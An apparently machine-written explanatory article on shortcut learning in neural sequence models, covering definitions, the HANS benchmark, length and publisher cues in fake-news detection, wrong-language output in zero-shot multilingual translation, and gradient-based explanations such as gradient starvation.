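# Shortcut learning in neural sequence models

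## What is a shortcut in a sequence model?

In shortcut learning, a model learns to get its answers by a simpler rule than the one its designers wanted. This rule, the shortcut, gives right answers on data like the training data but wrong answers elsewhere, and the errors usually follow a pattern. A fake news detector may judge articles by their length. A translation model may write English when the user asked for French. Image models can learn shortcuts too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray images but did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others.

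### How people train and test a sequence model

A sequence model takes a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs either a label or another list of tokens. A text classifier outputs a label, such as "fake" or "real". A language model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a whole text, the system picks a token, adds it to the end of the input and runs the model again. A translation model does the same, but its input also includes the source sentence.

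Training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, so that the correct outputs in a set of examples become as probable as possible. With N examples, each an input xᵢ with a correct output yᵢ, training looks for the θ that minimises

−(1/N) Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

This is maximum likelihood. When the output is a sequence, its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The formula has no term for how the model arrives at its probabilities, so two rules that give the same probabilities on all N examples get the same score.

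The usual check is a held-out test. Developers set aside a random part of the data, often a fifth, train the model on the rest, and score it on the part they set aside. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write this as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), where X is the input and Y the correct output. An out-of-distribution test uses data for which this equality fails, such as articles from a different source or sums longer than any in training.

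### Two definitions

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on the training data and the held-out test but fails out of distribution. Overfitting rules fit the training data but fail the held-out test, and many other rules a network could learn fail even on the training data. Only the intended rule does well on all three kinds of data.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when position no longer went with shape, because it had been using position to classify them. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have fitted the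 training pictures. The people who set the task chose shape as the right feature, and nothing in the training pictures indicated that choice.

A star in the top right corner is an agreeing case because the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answer. A star in the top left corner is a conflicting case because they give different answers.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, offer a formal definition. Let f* be the intended rule, 𝒳 the set of training inputs, and |f| the number of bits it takes to describe a rule f in some fixed code. A shortcut is then a rule r such that

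r(x) = f*(x) for every x in 𝒳, and |r| < |f*|.

Suppose the task is to recognise strings made of one or more zeros followed by the same number of ones, and the training set contains every string of zeros and ones up to four symbols long. Of these 31 strings, counting the empty one, only 01 and 0011 have the required form. A rule that accepts those two strings and rejects everything else classifies all 31 correctly, but it wrongly rejects 000111 and every longer string of the same form. The intended rule has to check that the zeros come first and that the two blocks have equal length, so a list of two short strings can take fewer bits to encode. In that case, a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its data would pick the list. The list needs another entry each time the maximum length goes up by two, while the intended rule stays the same size, so with enough data the list is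 no longer the shorter rule.

In their other example, the input is a graph with two marked nodes. In the positive training cases, the graph is a single ring with the marked nodes opposite each other. In the negative cases, it is two separate rings with one marked node on each. The intended rule is to measure the distance between the marked nodes around the ring, while the shortcut is to check only whether any path joins them.

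The definitions differ slightly. Yang and colleagues require the shortcut to agree perfectly with the intended rule on the training inputs, which rarely happens with real data. They also require the shortcut to be shorter, which Geirhos and colleagues do not. For most purposes, a rule counts as a shortcut if it agrees with the intended rule on all or nearly all of the training data and fails on inputs where the two rules disagree. Bits are only one measure of simplicity, and other work looks at how reliably a feature predicts the answer and how easily a network can extract it.

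### Telling a shortcut from other errors

The two-string list resembles memorisation but fails a different test. A model that has merely stored its training examples has no basis for answering held-out ones, so it does badly on them. The list gives the right answer for every string of up to four symbols, however they are sampled, and fails only on longer strings.

Missing knowledge and random error also differ from shortcuts, because neither ties wrong answers to a particular cue. Yang and colleagues measured this tie in a small model trained to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, with answers from 0 to 9, by writing out all the intermediate steps. In the training data, a value from one of the inner steps always equaled the final answer, so the model could copy it instead of doing the calculation. The model scored 100% on held-out expressions of the same kind. When the researchers changed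 the expressions so that this value no longer equaled the answer, accuracy fell to 7.0%, and 92.7% of the model's answers were the copied value. Random guessing would have matched that value about 10% of the time. Across six such set-ups with different planted cues, the model's answers followed the cue between 69.7% and 99.3% of the time after the cue stopped matching the correct answer.

When a task has only two possible answers, random guessing scores 50% on cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, while a model that follows the shortcut scores close to zero. A score far below chance is therefore much better evidence of a shortcut than a score at chance, which a model that has learned nothing could also get.

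### HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) is the best-known demonstration in text. It studies natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The standard training set, MNLI, has 392,702 such pairs. McCoy et al. suspected that models trained on it were answering "follows" whenever the hypothesis reused the words of the premise. That rule is usually right in MNLI, where they counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise only, so a model could get them right with a second crude rule.

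Their test set, HANS, covers the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it.

| Shortcut: answer "follows" if the hypothesis is... | Agreeing case | Conflicting case |
|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
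| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible, which stops a model from rejecting a hypothesis just because it sounds odd.

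They tested four models, including BERT, a Google language model that was then state of the art. BERT scored 84% on MNLI. All four models were nearly perfect on the agreeing cases, but most scores on the conflicting cases were under 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, like the doctors and the lawyer above. People also find HANS somewhat hard, with crowd workers scoring 76% and linguists 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "follows" (75%) or "does not follow" (77%), so their mistakes did not come from word overlap.

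BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge that HANS requires. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier tests in which it handled subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. They also retrained the models with 30,000 extra pairs built like those in HANS, and all but one, which had no access to word order, then did very well on HANS. Some of that gain may come from memorised templates, but it still shows that the other three models' earlier failure did not come from a limit on what they could represent.

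HANS is now partly outdated. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 82% with no training on the task, while BERT scored 52% in the paper's rerun. This BERT answered "follows" on 94.7% of the pairs rather than guessing at random. A model that always answers "follows" scores 50%, because that is the correct answer for half of HANS.

### Why a random split hides the shortcut

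When a dataset is split at random, the training and test data contain the same shortcut. If long articles are mostly fake in the full dataset, they are mostly fake in both parts, and a model that classifies articles by length scores well on both. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds that the validation data, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, has the same flaw, so high scores persist through model selection as well as final testing.

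A textbook bound on generalization error does not help distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. Yang and colleagues restate the bound: if a rule takes k bits to describe and fits n random training examples perfectly, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n. For a 100-bit rule, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.7%. It applies to both the shortcut and the intended rule, and it is tighter for the shortcut because the shortcut has a smaller k.

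McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that models with nearly the same held-out score can generalize very differently. They trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs, but their scores on the subject-object swaps in HANS ranged from 0% to 66%.

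Article length can also be a shortcut. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, to separate fake Urdu news from real. The fake articles in the training corpus averaged 117 words and the real ones 35, partly because genuine breaking news tends to arrive as short wire reports. With an ordinary 80/20 split, the model reached a macro F1 of 0.929 (a score averaged over the two classes, where 1 is perfect). Haroon then tested it on a second Urdu corpus, half fake and half real, where articles of both kinds are roughly 160 or 170 words long. The model labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles (99.7%) fake. Haroon reports a macro F1 of 0.005 for this test, which cannot be right, because labelling nearly everything fake in a balanced corpus gives an accuracy of about 0.5, which Haroon also reports, and a macro F1 of about 0.33.

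The collapse is real, but it is less clear how much of it comes from length, because the two corpora also differ in topic and source. A model trained on the second corpus, where length carries almost no information, did much better when tested on the first, with an F1 of 0.771, which supports the length explanation. Haroon also cut every article in the first corpus to 50 words and trained a new model, and F1 barely changed, to 0.922. This result settles little, because real articles averaged 35 words, so many of them were still shorter than the cap, and because a newly trained model is no evidence about what the original one relied on.

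Haroon's English results suggest a different cue, the publisher. In one corpus, every real article came from Reuters. Even simple word-frequency classifiers scored a perfect 1.000 on the held-out part of that corpus, and XLM-RoBERTa trained on it fell to 50% accuracy on another corpus. The sarcasm results are weaker evidence. Haroon attributes the collapse of a model trained on tweets and tested on forum posts to text length, but the ironic and ordinary tweets in the training data were equally long. Haroon also reports both that the run collapsed repeatedly and that a technical error prevented the run.

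### Two basic tests

One remedy is to score the conflicting cases separately, as HANS does. Ordinary data often contains a small number of conflicting cases too, and *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for them automatically. It takes a cue that is associated with a label, such as the word "never" with "contradiction" in MNLI, selects the training examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label, and counts how often the model predicts the cue's label anyway. If that rate is significantly higher than on examples without the cue, the model may be using the cue, or it may be reacting to something else that tends to accompany it.

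The other test addresses that doubt by changing one feature of an input and holding the rest fixed. Ravuru and Srivastava used one language model to rewrite examples so that the cue disappeared but the correct label stayed the same, and a second model to check the rewrites. They then measured how far the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue fell. Of ten cues their search found in MNLI, BERT depended on nine, and RoBERTa, a related model with more thorough pretraining, depended on six.

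A cue's correlation with a label poorly predicted whether a model relied on it. The odds of one label were ten times higher when the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no", but neither model depended on this pattern. In film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found words strongly associated with positive or negative labels, but removing them while keeping the sentiment hardly changed BERT's predictions.

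It is hard to edit an example so that only one cue changes. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 of their rewrites and found that 94 had kept the correct label. The rewrites often removed several cues at once, so the measured drop is an upper limit on what any one cue contributes. Templates give more control. For example, swapping "doctors" and "lawyer" in a HANS sentence changes who did what but keeps the same vocabulary. However, a template can only test a cue that someone has already thought of.

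## Why do translation models answer in the wrong language?

A multilingual translation model handles many languages with one set of parameters, so it needs a signal for which language to produce. Developers usually provide this with a language tag, an extra token attached to the text. To translate "Hello World!" into Spanish, they put a tag for Spanish in front of the English sentence or supply it as the first token of the output. Many systems also add a tag for the source language.

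Most training sets for these models pair English, the centric language, with every other language in both directions, because parallel text between two other languages, such as Romanian and Japanese, is scarce. With 50 languages, such a set covers 98 translation directions and leaves out the other 2,352. A trained model can also attempt the missing directions, which is called zero-shot translation. For example, a model that has learned to read French and write German may be able to translate French into German without having seen any French–German sentence pairs.

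Very often, the model writes English instead of the requested language. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model that was asked to translate the French sentence "Mettez-le sur quatre assiettes" into German and instead produced a good English translation, "Put it on four plates".

Researchers run a language detector over the outputs to measure the off-target ratio, the percentage of translations in a language other than the one requested. Wrong-language output also lowers BLEU, the usual score from 0 to 100 for word overlap with a human translation. In Wang and colleagues' (2022) tests, zero-shot translations averaged about 15 BLEU when they were in the right language and about 2 when they were in the wrong one. Some other quality scores miss the problem. *How Important is `Perfect' English for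 Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) points out that COMET, a score computed by a neural network, may be high for a Russian translation even when the request was for Ukrainian.

### Why the model can do without the tag

If a model is trained to translate only between English and each of French, German and Spanish, its training set has six directions. The intended rule is to write in the language that the tag names. A shortcut that picks the same language on every training example is to write English whenever the source is not English, and to use the tag only when the source is English. The two rules disagree only on the six zero-shot directions, such as French to German, which the training set does not contain.

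A clean English-centric dataset has no examples that contradict the translation model's shortcut, and neither does a held-out test set drawn from the same six directions. MNLI, by contrast, had a few pairs that contradicted the word-overlap shortcut.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations*, made the argument precise. They write i for the source language, j for the requested language and z for the language of the output. Ideally, j alone determines z, and the source sentence determines only the meaning. Maximum likelihood has no term that enforces this, so the model may pick up any dependence between i and z that exists in the training data. They measure the dependence by mutual information, whose standard definition is

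I(i;z) = Σ p(i,z) log₂ [ p(i,z) / (p(i) p(z)) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of source and output language. It is zero when the source language carries no information about the output language.

Suppose the six directions in the example are equally common, so each has p(i,z) = 1/6. English is the source half the time and the output half the time, and each other language is the source 1/6 of the time and the output 1/6 of the time. Every direction joins English to another language, so the fraction inside the logarithm is always (1/6) / (1/2 × 1/6) = 2, and I(i;z) is 1 bit. That bit determines whether the output is English. Any dataset with one centric language and equally common directions gives 1 bit, regardless of the number of languages.

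Adding the six missing directions lowers I(i;z), but not to zero, because the output language still can't be the same as the source language. With all twelve directions equally common, the fraction is (1/12) / (1/4 × 1/4) = 4/3, and I(i;z) is about 0.42 bits. Gu and colleagues describe the value for complete data of this kind as close to 0, which is a rough approximation for four languages and a good one for 100, where I(i;z) is about 0.01 bits.

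They also estimated I(i;z) from a model's actual outputs during training, and found that zero-shot BLEU fell as I(i;z) rose. This is weaker evidence about the cause than it looks, because I(i;z) rises automatically when a model starts translating everything into English (from 0.42 to 0.81 bits in the four-language example, if the test covers all twelve directions equally). Testing whether the training data are responsible requires changing the data.

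### Moving the centre

In *On the Shortcut Learning in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) built six datasets from the same six languages. Each dataset had a different centric language and a million sentence pairs for each of its five language pairs. They trained a model from scratch on each dataset, giving the source tag to the encoder, which reads the source sentence, and the target tag to the decoder, which writes the translation. They then tested each model on its 20 zero-shot directions.

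| Centric language | Zero-shot BLEU | Off-target ratio (%) | Wrongly in the centric language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.5 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Romanian | 19.8 | 23.6 | 23.3 |
| Japanese | 19.0 | 23.5 | 23.1 |
| German | 24.7 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| French | 24.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Chinese | 26.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 |

Nearly all the errors fell in the centric language, whichever it was. When the model with Chinese at the centre went wrong, it wrote Chinese. So the usual drift into English comes from the place of English in the training data and not from anything about English itself. (Models that started from pretrained weights made more of these errors on all six datasets.)

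Wang and colleagues (2024) also gave the English-centric model French sentences and varied the target tag. With no tag, it always wrote English. With a German tag, it wrote German 60% of the time and English the other 40%. English therefore seems to be the default for French input, and the tag only sometimes overrides it. A model that followed the shortcut strictly would have written English in every case.

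With a French tag, the model wrote French 97% of the time, although it had no French-to-French examples in training either. This result fits the explanation less well. Perhaps repeating French words is easier for the model than producing German ones, but the experiment does not establish this.

### Is the redundant tag really the cause?

The best direct test uses training data with two centric languages. If French is translated into English in some examples and into German in others, the source language no longer determines the output language, so the model has to use the target-language tag. Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on three such datasets, and 0.1% or 0.2% of translations were in the wrong language, compared with 36.2% when English was the only centric language.

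This result also counts against a simpler explanation, that the decoder favours whatever language it writes most often. If every language pair supplies the same amount of data, English makes up 50% of the outputs when it is the only centric language, and English and German together make up 56% when both are centric. A bias towards common output languages should therefore still have caused many errors, but there were almost none. The change in I(i;z) does not explain the drop in errors either, since on the same assumption it only falls from 1 bit to 0.70. The information the tag adds once the source language is known changes much more. For French input, it rises from zero with one centric language to 1 bit with two.

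The datasets with two centres also cover more language pairs and leave 12 zero-shot directions instead of 20. More data alone probably would not have had this effect, because a larger English-centric dataset, with 11 million sentence pairs in 16 languages, still gave an off-target ratio of 27.6%.

*Rethinking Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports a similar effect from adding a different task. A model trained only on German to English and English to French failed at German to French. It reached 31.1 BLEU on that pair after training also included a denoising task, in which the model restores a corrupted sentence in the same language. With this task, German input can lead to either German or English output, so the model again needs the tag to determine the output language.

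In *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023) made the source language easier for a model to recognise. Their English-centric model covered 11 languages and had an off-target ratio of 29%. When they gave each language its own tokens in the encoder and the decoder, so that any input token revealed the source language, the ratio rose to 84%. They interpret this to mean that the model had tied output language to input language and was ignoring the tag specifying the output language.

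Still, a redundant tag does not guarantee failure. Gu and colleagues trained one model on only two language pairs, Spanish–English and French–German, from Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament. The source language completely determines the output language in this data (I(i;z) is 2 bits), so the model could have ignored the tag. Yet it scored 27.5 BLEU from Spanish to French, which is well below the 42.0 of a model trained on all directions but much too high for a model that mostly produces English.

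The training data make the shortcut possible, but how much a model relies on it also depends on how the model is designed and trained. Gu and colleagues varied the batch size, the weight initialization method and the design of the attention mechanism, among other things. Nearly all the models did about equally well on the trained directions, but their zero-shot scores differed widely, and one design failed completely.

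This sensitivity may partly explain why the ratio ranges from 4.3% with Chinese at the centre to 36.2% with English. Wang and colleagues (2024) do not explain the spread. Writing system alone does not explain it either, since Japanese and Chinese are far apart in the table, and so are Romanian and French, which are related and share an alphabet. Another run might also put the languages in a different order, because the paper reports one ratio per dataset and zero-shot scores fluctuated during training.

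The mix of target languages probably matters too, since each dataset leaves different directions untrained. One of the English-centric models in Wang and colleagues (2022) produced the wrong language in 2.1% of translations into Japanese and 61.8% of those into French. But French is also a zero-shot target when the training data is centred on Chinese, and the average rate over all directions was only 4.3% in that case.

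### Other proposed causes

Faulty training examples are one cause. In OPUS-6, an English-centric set of six languages drawn from a public collection, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that 5.8% of the examples had a target sentence in the source language. About half of these were exact copies of the source. An English sentence paired with an English "translation" under a German tag trains the model to ignore the tag. When they removed these examples and trained again, the off-target ratio fell from 20.6% to 7.0%. They used the same language detector to clean the data and score the outputs, so errors in the detector could affect both steps, but BLEU also rose, from 12.3 to 14.1.

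Noise cannot be the whole cause. In a second dataset, WMT-6, only 1.5% of the examples were noisy, but the ratio was higher, at 37.8%, and it was still 23.9% after cleaning.

The shared vocabulary may also contribute. Multilingual models usually use one set of tokens for all languages, so the decoder can pick an English token while writing German. In French-to-German translation, Wang and colleagues (2022) found about 39% of the probability on tokens outside the German vocabulary. Blocking such tokens at the output cut the share of wrong-language translations on OPUS-6 from 20.6% to 7.2%, and combining this with cleaning the training data cut it to 3.1%.

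Chen and colleagues separated the languages' tokens in the decoder only. The off-target ratio, the share of translations in the wrong language, dropped from 29% to 5%, though the model grew from 308 to 515 million parameters. Splitting only the most widely shared tokens kept the vocabulary the same size and gave a ratio of 8%. They argue that when languages share tokens, the decoder gets only a weak signal of which language it is writing. Consistent with this, off-target ratios were higher between languages with similar token frequencies (the average correlation between the ratio and a measure of the difference was −0.77).

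Tan and Monz (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Variations in Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation Performance*, found that across 1,560 directions between 40 languages, zero-shot translation was better where the two languages shared more vocabulary. This appears to contradict Chen and colleagues, but they were predicting the output language rather than translation quality. Both findings could hold if similar languages are easier to confuse and also easier to translate between.

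Tan and Monz also conclude that wrong-language output is more likely a symptom of poor zero-shot translation than its root cause. They found that even among directions with off-target ratios under 5%, quality ranged from 0.1 to 34.6 on a variant of BLEU. This shows that a model can write in the right language and still translate badly, but not that poor translation ability causes wrong-language output. An output like "Put it on four plates" suggests that a model can translate the meaning correctly but into the wrong language.

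Reducing wrong-language output does not necessarily improve translation quality much. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) describes a search that takes language into account when it chooses between candidate translations. On a 100-language dataset, it cut the off-target ratio from 65.79% to 25.34% but raised BLEU by only 0.9.

A mismatch between training and use can also contribute. In training, the model is given the correct earlier tokens of each translation, but in use it continues from its own output, so one stray English word makes another more likely. *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* (2023) treats this mismatch as a crucial cause. The mismatch explains well how an error spreads through a sentence, but less fully why the first English word appears.

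### Remedies that keep all the data

Wang and colleagues' (2024) own remedy drops some of the training examples near the end of training. Several others keep everything.

Back-translation fills in the missing directions with synthetic examples. An existing model translates a real French sentence, or its English counterpart, into Spanish. The machine-made Spanish and the real French then form a Spanish-to-French training pair. A model that writes English for every Spanish sentence gets these new pairs wrong.

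Gu and colleagues tried this on United Nations documents in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Average zero-shot BLEU rose from 15.0 to 37.1, about the same as the 36.8 scored by a model trained on real examples for every direction. The traditional workaround, translating in two steps through English, scored 37.6 but takes longer.

Chen and colleagues used back-translation to reduce the share of translations in the wrong language (the off-target ratio) from 29% to 1%, and zero-shot BLEU rose from 10.2 to 16.4. However, the method took 24 GPU-days and nearly doubled the training time, and translation out of English fell from 24.8 to 23.4 BLEU. The number of translation directions that need synthetic data also grows with the square of the number of languages. *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation* (2020) made the method workable for 100 languages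 by generating synthetic examples during training for randomly chosen directions.

Moving the tags is far cheaper. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Language Tags Matter for Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation*, compared four arrangements on three English-centric datasets. The arrangements made almost no difference on the trained directions, where BLEU varied by less than 0.3 within each dataset. The off-target ratios (%) on zero-shot directions were another matter:

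| Tags | IWSLT17 (4 languages) | Europarl (4 languages) | TED talks (20 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target tag in encoder | 9.16 | 1.18 | 12.63 |
| Target tag in decoder | 29.50 | 1.13 | 58.47 |
| Source and target tags in encoder | 94.14 | 79.53 | 65.03 |
| Source tag in encoder, target tag in decoder | 48.87 | 2.26 | 77.02 |

A target tag in the encoder, with no source tag, was best or practically tied for best on all three. Leaving out the source tag removes the plainest marker of the source language, which is the cue the shortcut relies on. In a Russian-to-Italian example from Wu and colleagues, the model attended to the tag throughout the sentence when the tag was in the encoder, but attention to it faded after a few tokens when it was in the decoder. One example is weak evidence, and *LCS* (2024) still describes the reason for the differences between tag arrangements as unclear.

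Liu, Niehues and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Zero-Shot Translation by Disentangling Positional Information*, changed the encoder. An encoder is a stack of layers, each of which adds its input to its output through a residual connection. As a result, the encoder's third output vector still mostly describes the third input word, and the whole sequence keeps the source language's word order. A decoder trained to translate French only into English may then handle French word order badly when translating into German. Liu and colleagues removed the residual connection around the attention step in one middle layer, which lets the encoder rearrange the information.

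On a version of Europarl with no sentences shared between language pairs, the change raised zero-shot BLEU from 8.2 to 26.7 and barely affected the trained directions (35.6 to 35.4). The unmodified model had often written in English, even though the decoder received the requested language at every step. But on a small dataset of Indian languages, the same change raised zero-shot BLEU only from 0.8 to 2.3.

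Neither of these simple remedies works everywhere. The next table gives off-target ratios (%) from the two papers by Wang and colleagues. The default setup has a source tag in the encoder and a target tag in the decoder.

| Training data | Default | Target tag only, in encoder | Default tags, one residual connection removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six languages, English-centric (2024) | 36.8 | 1.8 | 18.5 |
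| OPUS-6 (2022) | 20.6 | 32.1 | 39.1 |
| OPUS-6, cleaned | 7.0 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| WMT-6 (2022) | 37.8 | 22.5 | 40.0 |
| WMT-6, cleaned | 23.9 | 10.4 | 22.4 |

Encoder tagging and residual removal both made the problem worse on raw OPUS-6. Bad training examples seem to be much of the reason, since after the data was cleaned, encoder tagging trailed the default by less and residual removal beat it. Without a source tag, the model also copied its input more often, and 9.3% of its zero-shot outputs on OPUS-6 were in the source language, compared with 0.2% for the default. Removing only the exact copies from the training data cut the encoder-tagged model's rate of wrong-language output from 32.1% to 12.3%.

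Both remedies also leave the shortcut available. A model without a source tag can still recognise French from its words. Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the source language from the encoder's output on Europarl. Removing the residual connection lowered the classifier's accuracy from 87.0% to 69.9%, but random guessing among the eight languages would score only 12.5%. The decoder could therefore still infer the source language most of the time.

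## Why does training favour the shortcut over the intended rule?

BERT learned to judge entailment by word overlap even though some of the MNLI training pairs contradict that rule. A rule's reliability therefore cannot be the only thing that determines whether training favours it.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the correct label in the training data) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). Word overlap is probably more available than who did what to whom, since a model can detect overlap just by matching tokens.

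The experiment uses artificial data so that the two properties can be varied independently. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, the shortcut feature and the core feature. The intended rule uses the core feature. Each number is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on μ if the label is +1 and on −μ if it is −1. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. This equals Φ(μ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so predictivity is 90% when μ is 1.28 and 85% when μ is 1.04.

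The network's only input is a vector of 100 numbers. Hermann and colleagues built it by multiplying each of the two hidden numbers by an amplification factor and by its own random direction vector, then adding the two resulting vectors. More amplification makes a feature stand out without changing its predictivity. They also tried nesting, where a feature first passes through random nonlinear layers that the network has to undo.

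Even an ideal classifier may use the shortcut, because the shortcut can carry information about the label that the core feature lacks. When the two features have predictivities of 85% and 90%, and are correlated as in these experiments, the ideal classifier weights the shortcut about 40% as heavily as the core feature. The researchers therefore measured shortcut bias, or how much more a trained network relies on the shortcut than the ideal classifier does.

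The core feature was always 90% predictive. When the shortcut was equally predictive, networks relied more on the shortcut if it was amplified more. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For example, networks showed a clear bias towards a shortcut that was 85% predictive and had 64 times the core feature's amplification. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear networks showed relatively little bias, but one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, was enough to produce the bias.

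A factor of 64 is extreme, but a smaller gap was enough in experiments with images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and varied the shapes' sizes to set how available each feature was. ResNet-18, a standard image network, was biased towards the circle when it had a fourfold advantage, even if its colour was less predictive. In a more realistic test, the network had to classify birds shown against land or water. Accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds rose when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

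### What the gradient does

The loss function helps explain why an available feature gets ahead. Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy, which is the maximum-likelihood objective applied to labels. Suppose a model gives each input a score f(x), and a positive score means the label +1. The margin is m = y·f(x), which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. The loss on one example is

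log(1 + e^(−m)),

and its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) is the sigmoid function.

For a linear model with f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, each step of gradient descent changes the weight wⱼ by the learning rate times the average of

σ(−m) · y · xⱼ.

The factor σ(−m) therefore scales each example's effect on the weight update. This factor is 0.5 at margin 0, close to 1 when the model is badly wrong, and close to 0 when the model is confidently right.

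Suppose x₁ is a shortcut feature of size 3 whose sign matches the label on 95% of examples, and x₂ is an intended feature of size 1 that always matches. If both weights start at zero, every example has a factor of 0.5, and the average gradients (with the sign that increases the weight) are:

- shortcut: 0.5 × (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3) = 1.35
- intended: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The shortcut's weight grows 2.7 times as fast as the intended feature's. The shortcut feature is also three times as large, so its contribution to the score grows 8.1 times as fast. If both features had size 1, the gradients would be 0.45 for the shortcut and 0.5 for the intended feature, and the intended feature's weight would grow faster.

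After the first step, the model correctly classifies every case where the shortcut and the intended rule agree, and the gradients from these cases shrink as their margins grow. The factor scaling an example's gradient falls from 0.5 at margin 0 to 0.018 at margin 4. The intended feature also predicts these examples correctly, but at that margin they barely change its weight. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the whole dataset in every step, the average gradient on the intended weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.15 in ten steps. The conflicting cases keep factors above 0.5 for as long as the model gets them wrong, but they make up only 5% of the data. The model takes a little over 200 steps to get them right.

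If the training data had no conflicting cases, every example would change the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1, and the weights would keep that ratio however long training went on. The model would then get every conflicting case wrong at test time. Clean English-centric translation data also lacks conflicting cases, although a translation model is far from linear.

### Gradient starvation

If one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some, the network soon identifies the class by the common feature, which leaves little gradient for learning the rarer one. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*.

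Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a definition. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i, and zⱼ* the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0,

that is, if strengthening i lowers the final response to j. They proved that the stronger of two coupled features starves the weaker one under cross-entropy with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The proof treats the network as linear in its parameters. As Hermann and colleagues point out, "strength" here mixes predictivity with availability.

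Weight decay stops the weights from growing forever. In the logistic example, training would then stop at a point where the shortcut still has a positive weight, so a difference in learning speed would have a lasting effect. Stopping training early can do the same.

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a small network on two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate.

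One remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared size of the network's outputs. This keeps margins small, so examples continue to contribute to the gradient. In a task that classifies hair in celebrity photographs as blond or dark, blond men make up only 0.85% of the training data. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst-scoring group from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 95% to 92%.

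Some of that gain may come from a weak baseline. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, got 73% on the worst group with ordinary training after tuning the learning rate and weight decay.

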